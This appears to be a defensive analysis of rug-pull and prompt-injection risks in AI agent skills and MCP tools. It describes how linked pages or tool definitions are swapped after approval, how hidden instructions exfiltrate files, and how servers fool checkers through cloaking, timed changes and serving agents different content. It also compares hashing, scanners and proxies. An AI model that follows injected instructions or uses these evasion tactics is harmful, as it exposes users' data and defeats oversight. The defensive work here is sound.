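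Some links point to a domain that the skill's author never controlled. Programmers often invent an address for an example, assuming that nobody will visit it. A few addresses, such as example.com, are reserved for this, but many that look equally fictional are real domains that anyone can register. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that the company Manifold Security found such domains in 359,000 files on GitHub and in 349 skills. The domains redirected some visitors to scams and used cloaking (showing different content to different visitors). The Hacker News' *Placeholder third-party[.]com Referenced Across 1,700+ Repositories Now Serves Malicious Content* (2026) describes one placeholder domain that showed Windows users a ClickFix lure, a fake prompt that persuades people to run a harmful command themselves.

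These scams targeted people, and a placeholder address in a code sample is not an instruction to visit it, so most of the 349 skills may never send an agent there. Cloaking is more worrying for a defender, because someone who opens the link to check it may see a harmless page. That limits what a user can learn by fetching a linked page again, even when it is the right page to watch.

### How many skills depend on outside content

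Published estimates of this exposure differ by a factor of four, mainly because they count different things. PromptArmor examined 1,046,413 skills and found that 52.1 per cent included at least one external package or web address. Li and colleagues cite a survey of 142,836 skills that counted only untrusted external sources of instructions and found them in 12.5 per cent.

PromptArmor's definition applies regardless of the source, so it counts a skill that links to Google's real documentation or uses a fixed version of a well-known Python package. The result is a broad measure of how many skills have some outside dependency, and it includes much ordinary, sensible software. A fixed version of a package is a much smaller risk than a web page that the agent rereads each time.

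The narrower survey depends on judging which sources deserve trust, and AIR's experiment shows how that judgment can fail. A reviewer who mistook AIR's domain for Google's would have left brand-landingpage out of the count. Distrusting every outside site would avoid that mistake but include many legitimate skills. An address that belongs to a respected developer during the survey may also belong to a stranger a year later. Because the two studies examined different collections of skills, the gap between 12.5 and 52.1 per cent does not measure growth or the share of skills whose outside sources are safe.

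Both percentages count skills whose behaviour somebody could change from outside, not skills known to be malicious. Nearly all of the people who could make those changes may be honest and careful. Far fewer skills are confirmed to be malicious. The technical report *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) identified 76 among the thousands its researchers collected. That count can miss skills that turn malicious later, because it includes only those that already looked or behaved badly when someone examined them. On the day AIR's skill passed its scans, it would correctly have been included in PromptArmor's count and left off a list of malicious skills.

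A company deciding what to review first can learn more from what the agent does with the outside content than from either percentage. A link's owner has little power if the link is only offered to the user as further reading, but much more if the skill tells the agent to open it on every run, follow the instructions there and install software without asking. The AIR skill did all of this in a few lines of setup instructions, and a count of links would have shown only that it contained two.

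### Are skills safer because they are static?

According to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), Noma Security argued in a whitepaper published in May that skills resist rug pulls because they are usually static files that users have to update by hand. Noma contrasted them with MCP servers configured to use the latest version of a package, which can fetch new code every time the agent loads.

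The argument is right about the files. Someone who installed a Paperclip skill on July 5 and never updated it would have kept the clean installation guide, whatever the attacker did to the repository on July 11. Users who set an MCP server to the latest version don't have this protection.

Manual updates protect less than they appear to, however. Orca Security found a marketplace whose update command refreshed all installed skills at once. A user who wanted a new feature in one skill would also have received every change to the others, including any malicious ones. Orca also found that installing a skill with the same name as an existing one silently replaced it. In both cases the user performs an action, as Noma's argument requires, but doesn't knowingly accept the changed skill.

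The argument fails entirely for skills that take instructions from a link. AIR's SKILL.md was the kind of static file that Noma describes, and it did not change when the page behind its link did. The user had nothing to update, so nothing prompted them to reconsider the skill. The whitepaper's own examples also undercut the argument. In one, ContextCrush, a developer asks a coding agent for help, and the agent pulls documentation from a poisoned library in Context7. Hidden instructions in the documentation tell the agent to copy local files into a GitHub issue that the attacker controls. As with AIR's instructions, the documentation reaches the agent at the moment of use.

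Noma's claim appeared about seven weeks before AIR's report, but Anthropic's documentation already warned about skills that fetch external URLs, as The Hacker News notes. Noma's "usually" allows for such exceptions. PromptArmor's count suggests that skills with some outside dependency are about as common as skills without one, so checking whether a given skill is static requires reading what it tells the agent to fetch.

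## The first view: fix what was approved

Most of the altered tools in the cases above kept their names, and users went on trusting those names. An obvious remedy is for the client to record a hash of exactly what the user approved and treat anything else as a new tool that needs a new approval. Shen and colleagues trace rug pulls to MCP's lack of content addressing, which identifies a tool by the hash of its content rather than by a name its owner can reuse.

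A hash comparison gives a definite answer, takes almost no compute, and doesn't require anyone to judge whether a new sentence looks suspicious. Clever wording doesn't help an attacker, because it detects any change to the text. The comparison also protects against gradual drift, which Shen and colleagues list as a form of rug pull. In gradual drift, a server turns a harmless tool into a harmful one through a series of small changes, none of them alarming alone. If the client always compares against the version the user approved, it will stop the tool at the first change. Comparing the full configuration entry closed the Cursor flaw, and a pinned definition would have exposed the changes in the WhatsApp and Deadbugz attacks.

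### ETDI: signed and versioned definitions

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, turned the idea into a proposed extension of MCP. The name stands for Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. A tool's provider adds a version number and a list of required permissions to the usual name, description and schemas, then signs the whole definition with a secret key. Any change requires a new version and a new signature. A client that receives a definition goes through these steps:

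1. It checks the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the tool if the signature is invalid.
2. It looks up the definition that the user last approved for this tool. If there is none, it asks the user to approve the tool.
3. If the version number matches the approved one, it hashes the definition and compares the result with the stored hash. On a mismatch, it logs possible tampering and asks the user to approve the tool again.
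4. If the version number is higher, it asks the user to approve the new version. If the number is lower, it logs a warning and follows the client's own policy, which may be to allow, warn or block.
5. It stores the accepted version, hash and permissions for the next comparison.

If the user refuses at any of these prompts, the client rejects the tool.

The signature stops outsiders from changing the definition, but not the provider or anyone who steals the provider's key. The stored hash detects changes by either, because it ties the approval to the text rather than the signer. The warning about older versions is useful because an old definition's signature stays valid even if the provider replaced that definition to fix a security problem.

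Bhatt and colleagues illustrate rug pulls with a tool called Daily Wallpaper, which has permission to use the internet and change the desktop background. Weeks after approval, its provider changes the program on the server so that it also searches the user's Documents folder for files with financial keywords and uploads them. The provider leaves the version at 1.0. Their design can miss this change. If the name, description, schema and listed permissions also stay the same, the client finds a matching hash at step 3 and lets the tool through.

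ETDI partly addresses this by optionally including in the definition a hash of the tool's API contract, which formally describes the requests that the service behind the tool accepts and the answers it returns. If the provider changes the contract, the definition changes too, and the user has to approve it again. However, a server can handle the same requests in a new way, so the wallpaper tool could keep its contract unchanged too. To stop it, the client would have to confine the tool to its listed permissions while it runs, rather than just compare hashes.

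ETDI has considerable drawbacks. Bhatt and colleagues list key management, added delay, extra work for server and client developers, and approval screens that users may not understand. Their prototype and security analysis don't test how often people would approve a harmful change when prompted. Above all, ETDI works only if both servers and clients adopt it.

Li and colleagues describe an earlier, stricter format, ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI introduced in 2023. Each plugin had a formal manifest that limited what it could do, and OpenAI reviewed every plugin before publication. But writing a manifest took programming skill, and the format couldn't express long procedures. Few developers or users adopted it, and OpenAI shut it down in April 2024.

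### Pinning without the server's help

A client can make the comparison without a signature from anyone. AI SDK's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, part of the documentation for Vercel's toolkit for building AI applications, describes two functions that do this. `fingerprintTools` hashes each tool's description, input schema and title. The developer runs it after a person has reviewed the tools, and stores the result. Each time the application fetches the list again, it recomputes the hashes and passes both sets to `detectToolDrift`, which reports any tool that has changed or appeared since the review. The toolkit takes no further action, so the application has to block the tool, ask for approval or raise an alert.

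A pin only catches changes to the fields it covers. The AI SDK's list doesn't include annotations, the hints a server uses to mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Yet the same page gives a sample approval policy that runs a tool without asking if the server marks it read-only. A developer who adopts that policy should pin the annotations too, since a server could otherwise relabel a tool without changing its hash.

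*Tool Fingerprinting*, a guide for FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, starts with a narrower fingerprint made from the tool's name, version and input schema. It lets developers choose whether to add the description. This suits the guide's purpose of helping gateways and similar systems detect a changed schema. A fingerprint without the description would be a poor defence against rug pulls, because the WhatsApp attack changed only the description.

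Teams can also build pins into their existing workflow. In DataStax's guide *MCP trust*, the pins sit in a file beside the project's source code, and an automated check fails if the current definitions don't match them. A developer who meant to change a definition updates the pins and submits the file with the rest of the change, so the reviewer sees exactly which definitions changed. If nobody meant to change anything, *MCP trust* advises the team to investigate before trusting the tool. This takes little effort, but a check that runs when developers submit code covers only the definitions the server sends at that moment. It can miss a server like Deadbugz, which sent its altered list after a client's third tool call.

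A developer can avoid the comparison by copying the definitions into the application. Vercel's *Generate static AI SDK tools from MCP servers with mcp-to-ai-sdk* presents a program that does this. The model then reads the stored copy, so a new description on the server never reaches it. The application also stops receiving new tools and corrected descriptions, which the AI SDK would otherwise pick up automatically.

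The copied tools still call the original server, so none of these methods keeps a tool's behavior from changing. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 7 of 59 real tools changed their responses over eleven weeks even though their versions stayed pinned.

### Checking at every call

When a check runs matters as well as what it covers. In *ToolContractGate*, Gupta (2026) built a gate that compares each tool call with a stored contract, using ten checks of details such as the tool's name, version and inputs. One check relies on a hash of the approved API specification, but the gate computes that hash only at startup and then reuses it. When Gupta edited a specification file after startup, the gate's decisions did not change until it was restarted, when it marked the affected contracts as invalid.

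Gupta's main result doesn't bear on this weakness. The gate detected all 35 unsafe cases in a set of 45 and blocked none of the safe ones, but none of the cases had a mismatched hash. Switching the hash check off didn't change the score.

Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, close the gap by recomputing the hashes at every call. Their system creates a certificate when a developer registers a tool. The certificate contains hashes of the tool's compiled code, source and dependencies. If any of the three has changed when the tool is called, the system aborts before interpreting the call's arguments. This could have stopped the attack in SafeDep's example, where a skill's script loads the latest version of a package called halo4. A harmful release of halo4 would change the dependency hash, provided the hash covers the packages the script actually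 loads.

This design ties trust to content more tightly than the others here, but it works only if the code is on a machine the user controls, so it can't cover the program behind a remote MCP server.

### One hash, two pages

Checking a skill more often does not help when the content that changes is on a page the skill merely links to. The agent's behavior depends on both the skill and the page, but a hash check or static scan examines only the skill. If the page goes from harmless to harmful while the skill stays the same, the verdict stays the same too, so it must be wrong either before or after the change.

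Suppose a company installs a skill that files travel expenses. Its SKILL.md file tells the agent to read the current expense rules at a web address and follow them. A reviewer checks the skill's folder on March 3, and somebody rewrites the web page before June 3.

| | March 3 | June 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the skill folder | 7d41… | 7d41… |
| Page behind the link | Spending limits and exchange rates | The same rules, plus an instruction to send all receipts to an outside address |
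| Verdict on the folder | Safe | Safe |
| What the agent does | Files the claim | Files the claim and sends the receipts away |

A stricter scanner might label the skill "unsafe" instead. That would be correct in June, but in March it would have rejected a useful and harmless skill. A better model, a longer list of suspicious patterns or a more patient human reader would have the same problem, because what changed between the two days is outside the folder. Hashing the folder before every call wouldn't detect the change either, because the hash would always be 7d41….

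The reviewer can open the link in March and base the verdict on both *a* and the March page. That would catch a page that is already harmful, but the verdict still can't cover the June page. AIR's experiment relied on this kind of delay.

The same reasoning applies to a remote MCP server, where the pinned definition is *a* and the program the operator can replace belongs to *R*.

### Warning about the link itself

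The obvious reply is that a scanner can warn that the agent will obey the page, even without knowing what the page will contain next month. The link is part of the artifact, so the scanner can consider it when judging the artifact. Its verdict would then change from "safe" to "safe for as long as this page is".

Snyk's scanner has two warnings of this kind, and Snyk's *ai-research-skills* (2026), an audit shown on skills.sh, contains both. Snyk issued the first, for exposure to third-party content, because the skill tells the agent to read a public web page and follow its instructions. It issued the second, for an "unverifiable external dependency", because the installer downloads and runs a package. Snyk rated both medium. Both findings are accurate, and a hash can't detect either kind of exposure.

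Whether such a warning is useful depends on how many harmless skills receive it as well. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, ran Snyk's scanners over the ClawHub marketplace, the 100 most used skills on skills.sh, and 76 skills that they had confirmed as malicious:

| Warning | ClawHub | Top 100 on skills.sh | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
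| Unverifiable dependency | 2.9% | 2% | 21% |
| Third-party content | 17.7% | 9% | 54% |

Malicious skills were about seven times as likely as ClawHub skills in general to have an unverifiable dependency, so Snyk's warning about these dependencies is some evidence that a skill is malicious. But only 76 of the 3,984 skills in the study were known to be malicious. If the ClawHub percentage applies to all 3,984, about 116 skills received the warning, including about 16 of the malicious ones. Roughly six in seven flagged skills were therefore not known to be malicious, and about four in five malicious skills were not flagged. However, the warning is about what might happen later, so counting skills that were already malicious can't properly test it.

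Individual audits show how ordinary the flagged links can be. Snyk's *synthetic-monitoring* (2026) gives the dependency warning for two routine setup steps for GitHub's automation service. Snyk's *virtual-agent/web* (2026) gives it for an example that loads a script from Zoom's own domain. Snyk gave the Zoom script a risk score of 1.00, the highest in these audits, and gave 0.80 to the skill that tells the agent to follow instructions on a web page. Users who see the same medium warning in all these cases get little help finding the one that matters, and may well stop reading the warnings.

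A broader rule that warned about every web address would be worse, because it would flag at least a third of all skills. For *Malicious Or Not*, the study that found the abandoned repositories, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) extracted the web addresses from all the skills they had collected. At least one domain hosted in North America appeared in 54.3 per cent of skills on ClawHub and 34 per cent on GitHub. Many of these addresses are presumably just references for human readers.

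According to secure.software, a reference site on the risks of software packages, open-source components rarely load dependencies from outside the project's official repository. A reviewer can therefore reasonably investigate every case. But reading instructions from elsewhere is a normal way to build skills, so a warning can identify the pages a company depends on, but the company still has to make a decision about each one.

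### Putting the page inside the package

A skill's author can also avoid the link by copying the remote page into the skill's folder and telling the agent to read the local file. The hash then covers everything the agent will follow. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend self-contained skills of this kind, with marketplaces in charge of updates. If brand-landingpage had included a copy of Google's documentation instead of a link, AIR would have had no page to replace. A marketplace could go further and refuse any skill that takes instructions from outside its package.

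Holzbauer and colleagues similarly recommend that skills.sh and SkillsDirectory distribute skill files themselves, as ClawHub does, instead of sending users' software to GitHub for them. This would prevent the new owner of an abandoned repository from serving altered skills through the old listing, but it would not change any links inside those skills.

The first drawback of a local copy is that it goes out of date, which is a problem for software as new as the Stitch development kit. An agent that follows last spring's guide may install a version that no longer works or call functions that no longer exist.

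A copy also misses corrections. If a publisher discovers that its setup instructions expose users' access keys, it can fix a live page for everyone at once, but each stored copy stays wrong until somebody replaces it, like the outdated MCP servers in Glow Labs' study. Each update also needs a new review, and a team that has to approve one every week will probably start approving without reading.

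Some skills need a live source to be useful. Snyk's *data-capture-sdk* (2026) flags a skill from Scandit, which makes barcode-scanning software, because the skill fetches the current lists of products and features before recommending one. If it used a year-old copy of those lists, its recommendations would be out of date.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is a harder case. Its "heartbeat" skill runs unattended every few hours. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reproduce its instructions, which tell the agent to check for a new version and download any it finds over the installed files. Moltbook's operator can therefore change what every user's agent does without anyone reviewing the change. Hashing the folder periodically would detect this because the files change, but it would flag every legitimate update too. Users of the skill have to choose between automatic updates and keeping the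 version they approved.

One compromise is to allow remote data but forbid remote instructions. This would permit Scandit's product list and block Moltbook's self-updating instructions. An attacker could still inject a prompt by putting an instruction in the data, but the rule would remove the most dangerous arrangement, in which a skill instructs the agent in advance to obey whatever a page contains. A local copy seems worth its drawbacks for installation steps and company rules, which change slowly, but not for prices, news or product lists, which are fetched remotely to keep them current.

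### How well scanners judge a fixed package

Copying a page into the package lets reviewers check it just once. Somebody still has to decide whether the text is safe, and the hash preserves that decision even if it was wrong. Static scanners do much of this work because there are so many skills to review.

In *AgentTrap*, Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested six scanners on the skill packages from 91 malicious and 50 benign tasks. Ten of the malicious tasks came from widely downloaded skills on ClawHub. The researchers built the other 81 by adding harmful behaviour to popular, benign skills. Each scanner received the complete package, with its instructions, scripts and configuration files, but no record of an agent using it.

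| Scanner | Malicious flagged (of 91) | Benign flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, static rules | 26 | 5 |
| MalBench, static rules | 31 | 7 |
| MalBench, with a language model | 44 | 3 |
| SkillScan, with a language model | 50 | 4 |
| VirusTotal, package upload | 0 | 0 |
| AgentTrap's own language-model judge | 80 | 2 |

The best outside scanner, SkillScan, missed 41 of the 91 malicious packages. AgentTrap's own judge did much better, which suggests that a language model with a good prompt can catch many attacks that fixed rules miss. But the team that wrote the judge's prompt also designed most of the attacks, so the figure of 80 is probably optimistic for attacks designed by other people.

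False alarms matter more in a marketplace than in this test, because most skills there are benign. About 1.9 per cent of the skills in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' study were malicious, which would mean about 190 in a marketplace of 10,000. At the rates measured in AgentTrap, its own judge would flag about 170 of those and nearly 400 benign skills. SkillScan would flag about 105 malicious skills and nearly 800 benign ones. These figures are rough because the test had only 50 benign tasks, and the researchers chose ones that need powerful permissions, which may make them look riskier than the average skill.

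The VirusTotal result may also depend on the kind of check used. Zhuang and colleagues uploaded each package as a zip file, and they attribute the zero detections to antivirus engines that look for known strings, addresses and file hashes. On ClawHub, Holzbauer and colleagues found that 36.2 per cent of the 12,213 skills that VirusTotal had scanned failed its check. According to *The sorry state of skill distribution*, by the security company Trail of Bits, the marketplace's version of VirusTotal includes a scanner based on a language model, so the two results probably come from different kinds of check. In June 2026, Trail of Bits also reported that harmful skills it had written passed the marketplace scanners it tested.

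Scanners also disagree with one another. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on the 27,111 skills.sh skills that all five had examined. Together the scanners flagged 8,402 skills, but 6,032 of these were flagged by only one scanner, and just 33 by all five. Across the study's two marketplaces, individual scanners failed between 3.8 and 41.9 per cent of skills. Some disagreement is natural, since one scanner may look for stolen passwords and another for risky links. But whether a skill gets a clean result may depend mostly on which scanner the marketplace chose.

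Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that most of the flags were false alarms. They took 2,887 skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model analysis had rated as dangerous, then had a model examine the GitHub repository around each one. Only 0.52 per cent, about 15 skills, were in repositories that the model also classified as malicious. This is good evidence that scanners flag too many skills when they check them in isolation, but weaker evidence that the remaining skills are safe, because the model read only short extracts from each repository and an attacker can copy a legitimate one. The karli-paperclip account copied the whole of the genuine Paperclip project before changing anything, so its skills would have closely matched the rest of the repository.

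## The second view: keep snapshots and fetch again

Pinning cannot prevent changes to a page on somebody else's server, so a second defence is to monitor the page. A checker stores a snapshot, a dated copy of the remote content as the reviewer saw it. It then downloads the content again at intervals and stops the tool if the two versions differ. In the example of the expense-claims skill, anyone who had saved the rules page in March could have found the added instruction in June by comparing the two versions.

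The same comparison would have exposed AIR's swap of the Stitch documentation. After that experiment, The Hacker News advised companies to recheck skills when anything changes, because a clean result at installation doesn't guarantee that a skill stays safe if it depends on a link that someone else can edit.

MCP tools also change often, mostly for honest reasons. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 servers through 9,273 published versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5 per cent of the tools each server started with and removed another 22.1 per cent. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found 370 servers in the official MCP registry, the project's public list of servers, that had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping their name. Kraishan expects that most of these were routine migrations, but neither the registry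 nor a client can tell a migration from a takeover.

### From a list of links to a stored snapshot

A full check of a tool's remote content has seven steps:

1. List every remote reference that the agent may follow.
2. Open each one, record any redirects and the final address, and add the onward links that the agent would also follow.
3. Download the content at each final address.
4. Canonicalise it, which means putting it into a standard form so that irrelevant differences vanish.
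5. Compute its hash, and store the hash with the date and a complete copy for the reviewer to read.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on a schedule.
7. Compare the new hash with the stored one. If they differ, hold the tool, so that no agent can use it until someone has looked at the change.

The list is hard to make because skills have no standard way to declare what they depend on. According to *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026), dependencies may appear in the header of SKILL.md, in the written instructions or in the scripts, so a search for web addresses can miss a package that the instructions mention by name. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) recommends checking each external address against the skill's stated purpose. Deleting an address that serves no purpose also leaves one fewer page to watch.

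A link often doesn't reveal where it leads. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) collected 6,499 advertising links from the results that MCP tools return, and 64.9 per cent concealed their destination. Most of those went through a redirect on the server operator's own host, which the operator can point elsewhere without changing the link. Onward links matter too, because in the Paperclip campaign the harmful text was in an installation guide, and some skills reached it only through another skill. Web pages link to one another without end, so a sensible limit is for the checker to fetch only what the instructions direct the agent to read or run, and note the links it leaves out.

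Somebody has to read the first snapshot. Aguara, a scanner that compares file hashes between scans, has no earlier hash to use on its first scan, so the comparison can't show whether the first version was already malicious. Its documentation calls this a "first-scan blind spot."

Failed downloads need a separate rule. Liu and colleagues tested 1,869 remote MCP servers every week and found that the share that worked fell from 72.7 per cent to 52.0 per cent in twelve weeks. A checker that counts an error as "no change" would report many tools as safe without having seen their content. It is better to retry and, if the download still fails, mark the content as unknown and suspend the tool. Suspending it does little harm if the server is really down, and a server that responds to agents but not to the checker deserves a closer look.

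### Differences that don't matter

Without canonicalisation, a checker flags differences that don't matter. The scanner in Bharti's *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) removed surrounding spaces from each server description before hashing it. A later analysis hashed the raw text instead, and 34 of the 781 descriptions it flagged as changed had not changed. Bharti advises preparing the text exactly as the original scanner did or calling the same code.

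Other false alarms depend on the kind of content. Two copies of a tool's input schema can list the same parameters in different orders, so trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* recommends sorting the parameters and hashing each tool separately. For tool responses, Chen and colleagues also drop named fields that change on every call, such as timestamps and request numbers.

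If the checker drops a field before hashing, an attacker can put text in that field and the hash will still match. If the agent reads the "last updated" line, the checker should confirm that the line contains only a date before ignoring it. When the content is a script, the checker should also be careful about ignoring spaces and line breaks, since they can change what some programs do.

### Tools that already fetch again

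Several products carry out parts of this procedure. Snyk's *Agent Scan* connects to the MCP servers on a computer and retrieves their current tool descriptions, and its background mode repeats the scan at regular intervals. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, covers Agent Scan under its earlier name, MCP-Scan, and lists rug pulls among the risks the scanner looks for in tool metadata before the tools run. AI Security Gateway's *MCP Tool Change Monitor* records a baseline of the tool definitions when a company sets up its proxy, then sends an alert when one changes.

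These products mainly watch tool definitions. Snyk describes live retrieval for MCP servers, not for the web pages that a skill links to. Aguara works entirely offline and, according to its documentation, doesn't detect server-side changes to a remote service. A company that wants to watch a page like AIR's would probably have to build that monitoring itself.

Fetching also carries risks for whoever runs the check. To get a local server's tool descriptions, Snyk's scanner must start the server by running the command in its configuration entry. If somebody has altered that command, the scan runs the altered version. Snyk therefore recommends a sandbox for untrusted configurations, and the scanner asks the user before starting each server. The scan also sends skills, tool names and descriptions to Snyk for analysis, which some companies may not want.

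### How long a change goes unnoticed

If a checker fetches a page every *T* hours and the page changes at a random moment, the next check comes *T*/2 hours later on average. If 1,000 people have installed the tool and each uses it three times a day, it runs 3,000 times a day. With a daily check, the average delay is 12 hours, so the tool runs about 1,500 times before the checker finds the change.

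| Time between checks | Mean delay | Mean runs before detection | Most runs before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 63 | 125 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 10,500 | 21,000 |

If everyone runs the tool at eight-hour intervals, a daily check lets the changed page reach about 830 of the 1,000 users on average. Daily checks are therefore poor protection against a page that steals a password on the first visit, but much more useful against a change that would otherwise last for weeks. The altered Paperclip guide stayed on skills.sh from July 11 to August 2, and a marketplace that compared its listings daily would have found it by July 12.

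The average also assumes that the change comes at a random moment. The page's owner can see the checker's visits in the server logs and make the change just after one, which raises the delay to nearly *T*. The checker may also miss a brief change. If the harmful version is up for two hours, a daily check has a 1 in 12 chance of falling within that time, while about 250 runs will take place in it. If the checks follow a fixed schedule, the owner can reduce that chance to zero by making the change between them, so checks should come at unpredictable times.

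Finding the change doesn't stop it unless the checker can also suspend the tool on every machine. Where it can't, the delay lasts until each user hears about the problem.

### Eighty-nine days of the MCP registry

Bharti's study is useful for planning such checks because it measured how often registered text changes and which servers change it. Bharti runs mcpindex.ai, a commercial service that screens MCP servers and copies the official registry every four hours. The saved copies gave 120 observations between April 30 and July 28, 2026, covering 19,099 servers. The registry grew from 3,510 entries to 18,966 in that time. For each server, Bharti hashed both the whole registry record and the description alone.

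Within 30 days, 11.9 per cent of records and 3.3 per cent of descriptions had changed. Among servers with enough observations to compare, three quarters never changed their record during the study, while the 5 per cent that changed most often accounted for 61 per cent of all changes.

This unevenness makes it easy to misjudge how fast a review goes out of date. On a typical day, 1.47 per cent of records changed. If each day's changes had occurred in a random set of servers, about 36 per cent of records would have changed within 30 days. That is three times the share Bharti measured, because much of the daily activity came from the same servers changing repeatedly.

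The share of descriptions that change also understates the work of reviewing them. Spread over a month, 3.3 per cent of the registry comes to about 20 changes a day, but Bharti counted 38.7 a day over the last 30 days. The first figure is lower because it leaves out servers that joined during the month and counts a server once however often it changes. Someone who has to review every new description should plan for the higher number.

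Concentrating checks on servers that have changed before would miss many later changes. Bharti ranked servers by their past changes and found that the top 5 per cent included only about 20 per cent of the servers that later changed their descriptions, even excluding servers that were not yet in the registry when Bharti made the ranking.

A server's past changes help predict future ones, but few servers have any. In Bharti's comparison of the two halves of the study, 13.8 per cent of servers that had changed their description in the first half did so again in the second, against 2.8 per cent of the others. In a registry of 1,000 servers at these rates, about 50 would have changed their description before. About 7 of those would change it again, and about 27 of the other 950 would change theirs. Checking all 50 would therefore catch about 7 of the 34 changes, or roughly 20 per cent. History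 can't help choose which servers to check after those 50, because none of the rest has changed before.

New servers change more than older ones, and about half of all description changes came from servers that joined after Bharti made the ranking. When those servers are counted, the top 5 per cent of the ranking included only about 10 per cent of the servers that changed their description.

Bharti recommends tying each verdict to the hash of the text that the reviewer judged and reviewing the text again whenever the hash changes. Hashing takes little compute, so a checker can cover every server instead of guessing which ones to watch. Only the roughly 39 descriptions that change each day then need a new review. Bharti adds a periodic review of the whole registry to catch new servers and anything the comparison missed. With about 19,000 servers, a weekly sweep requires roughly 2,700 reviews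 a day and a monthly one about 630. An automated screen could handle either rate, but both are probably too high for human reviewers.

Bharti also found a fault in mcpindex.ai that would affect any checker. Of 18,543 current verdicts, 747 applied to descriptions that the registry no longer published. In 368 cases, the publisher had changed the text after the review. In the other 379, the scanner was using an old copy of the registry, so the text was already out of date when it was checked. The service now rejects copies more than 24 hours old. Outsiders can't repeat these counts because Bharti hasn't released the verdicts, but the date that matters for a snapshot is when the checker downloaded the text, not when somebody reviewed it.

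The study's main limitation is that it observed registry descriptions rather than the tool definitions that a live server sends in answer to `tools/list`. A registry description is a blurb of at most 100 characters that the model never has to see, and Kraishan found no tool definitions in any of the registry's 72,606 version records. A server could keep its blurb and rewrite every tool, and Bharti would have counted it as unchanged. The 3.3 per cent therefore cannot show how often live definitions change or turn harmful. The reasons the ranking failed may well apply to live definitions too, because new tools with no history will be common in any growing marketplace.

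Kraishan's headline figure, that 51.1 per cent of servers changed what they advertised, covers only servers with more than one published version. The servers that changed make up 21 per cent of all 21,643 in the registry, close to the quarter that changed in Bharti's study.

### When the checker and the agent get different answers

All of this assumes that the server sends the checker the same content it sends the agent, but it can vary its reply by network address, login, or the browser details in each request. Some websites already serve misleading content to the bots they detect, according to *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026). AI agents are often easy to recognise because, as *A Whole New World* (2025) explains, they look far more alike to a website than human visitors do.

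Outside the laboratory, the Deadbugz server changed its definitions only after a client's third tool call. A checker that requested the tool list every hour but never called a tool would have received the harmless definitions each time.

A matching hash is therefore direct evidence about the checker's copy but only indirect evidence about the agent's. A mismatch still shows that the content changed for at least one visitor. A company is more likely to receive the same content as its agents if it fetches from the same network, with the same software and the same kind of account. But it can't imitate every detail that a server might use to tell them apart, and Deadbugz relied on the client's history, which a fresh request doesn't have.

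### Checking what the agent is about to read

It is better to check the reply the agent receives than to fetch a separate copy for checking. A proxy, which is a program that passes messages between the agent and the server, can compare the server's reply with the approved snapshot before the model sees it. The server then can't send different text to the checker and the agent.

The underlying problem is that something can change after a program checks it but before the program uses it. Security engineers call this time-of-check to time-of-use. The standard remedy is to check as close to the moment of use as possible, and *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) applies it to agents that operate a web browser. Its validator looks for relevant changes to the page immediately before each click or keystroke and pauses if it finds any.

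Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) describes a proxy of this kind for MCP, called mcp-context-protector. It blocks a new server completely until the user reads and approves the server's general instructions, tool descriptions and parameter descriptions, then saves the approved text. If a tool's description or parameters later change, the proxy withholds only that tool from the client. If the server's general instructions change, it blocks the whole server. Either block lasts until the user approves the new text.

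Such a proxy would have withheld the altered definitions in both the WhatsApp and Deadbugz cases. For definitions that pass through it, the delay in the table above and the number of runs before detection both fall to zero.

For an ordinary web page, the client or a web proxy could do the same job. When the expense skill sends the agent to the rules page, the client would download the page once, compare it with the March snapshot, and give the model that copy if the hashes match. The agent must not download the page again after the check, since the server could send a different page the second time.

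At least one attempt to close this gap has worked less well than the principle suggests. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built 66 tasks in which something an agent had checked might change before the agent used it. Combining rewritten prompts, monitoring for changes, and merging the check and the use into one tool reduced the share of vulnerable runs from 12 to 8 per cent. They did not test a proxy that withholds all unapproved text, so the result provides little evidence about that design, but it is a reason not to rely on the agent's own planning.

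#### The price of a proxy

Speed is a weak objection. *Cartograph* (2026) measured a gateway in front of an MCP server and found that it added about 5 milliseconds, or 0.8 per cent, to a call. Gupta's gate took 0.18 milliseconds on average to reach a decision. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026), which tested a proxy that controls access to tools, compares such delays with the half-second to 30 seconds that a model typically takes to respond. These were small tests on single machines, and a busy company network would add more delay, but the delay could grow a lot before users noticed.

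The greater burden is on people's time, because every legitimate update to a tool blocks it until somebody reads the new text. Trail of Bits warns that users of frequently updated servers will tire of the alerts, miss a real attack or give up on the controls, and suggests that security engineers review such servers centrally. trackr.live reports that most alarms come from a company's own developers and from routine package updates. It also says that servers still under development are the most common reason teams turn this kind of detection off. It gives no figures, but its account is consistent with how often Liu and colleagues found that tools change.

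A proxy also has to be in the right place. trackr.live points out that a gateway on the company network misses messages to and from an MCP server running on a developer's laptop, because they never leave the laptop. Trail of Bits' program avoids this by running on the laptop as a wrapper around the server, but somebody has to configure it in every client. Neither arrangement covers downloads made by a script that a skill runs. A proxy for web pages must also decrypt the agent's traffic to read it, which gives whoever runs the proxy access to passwords and private documents.

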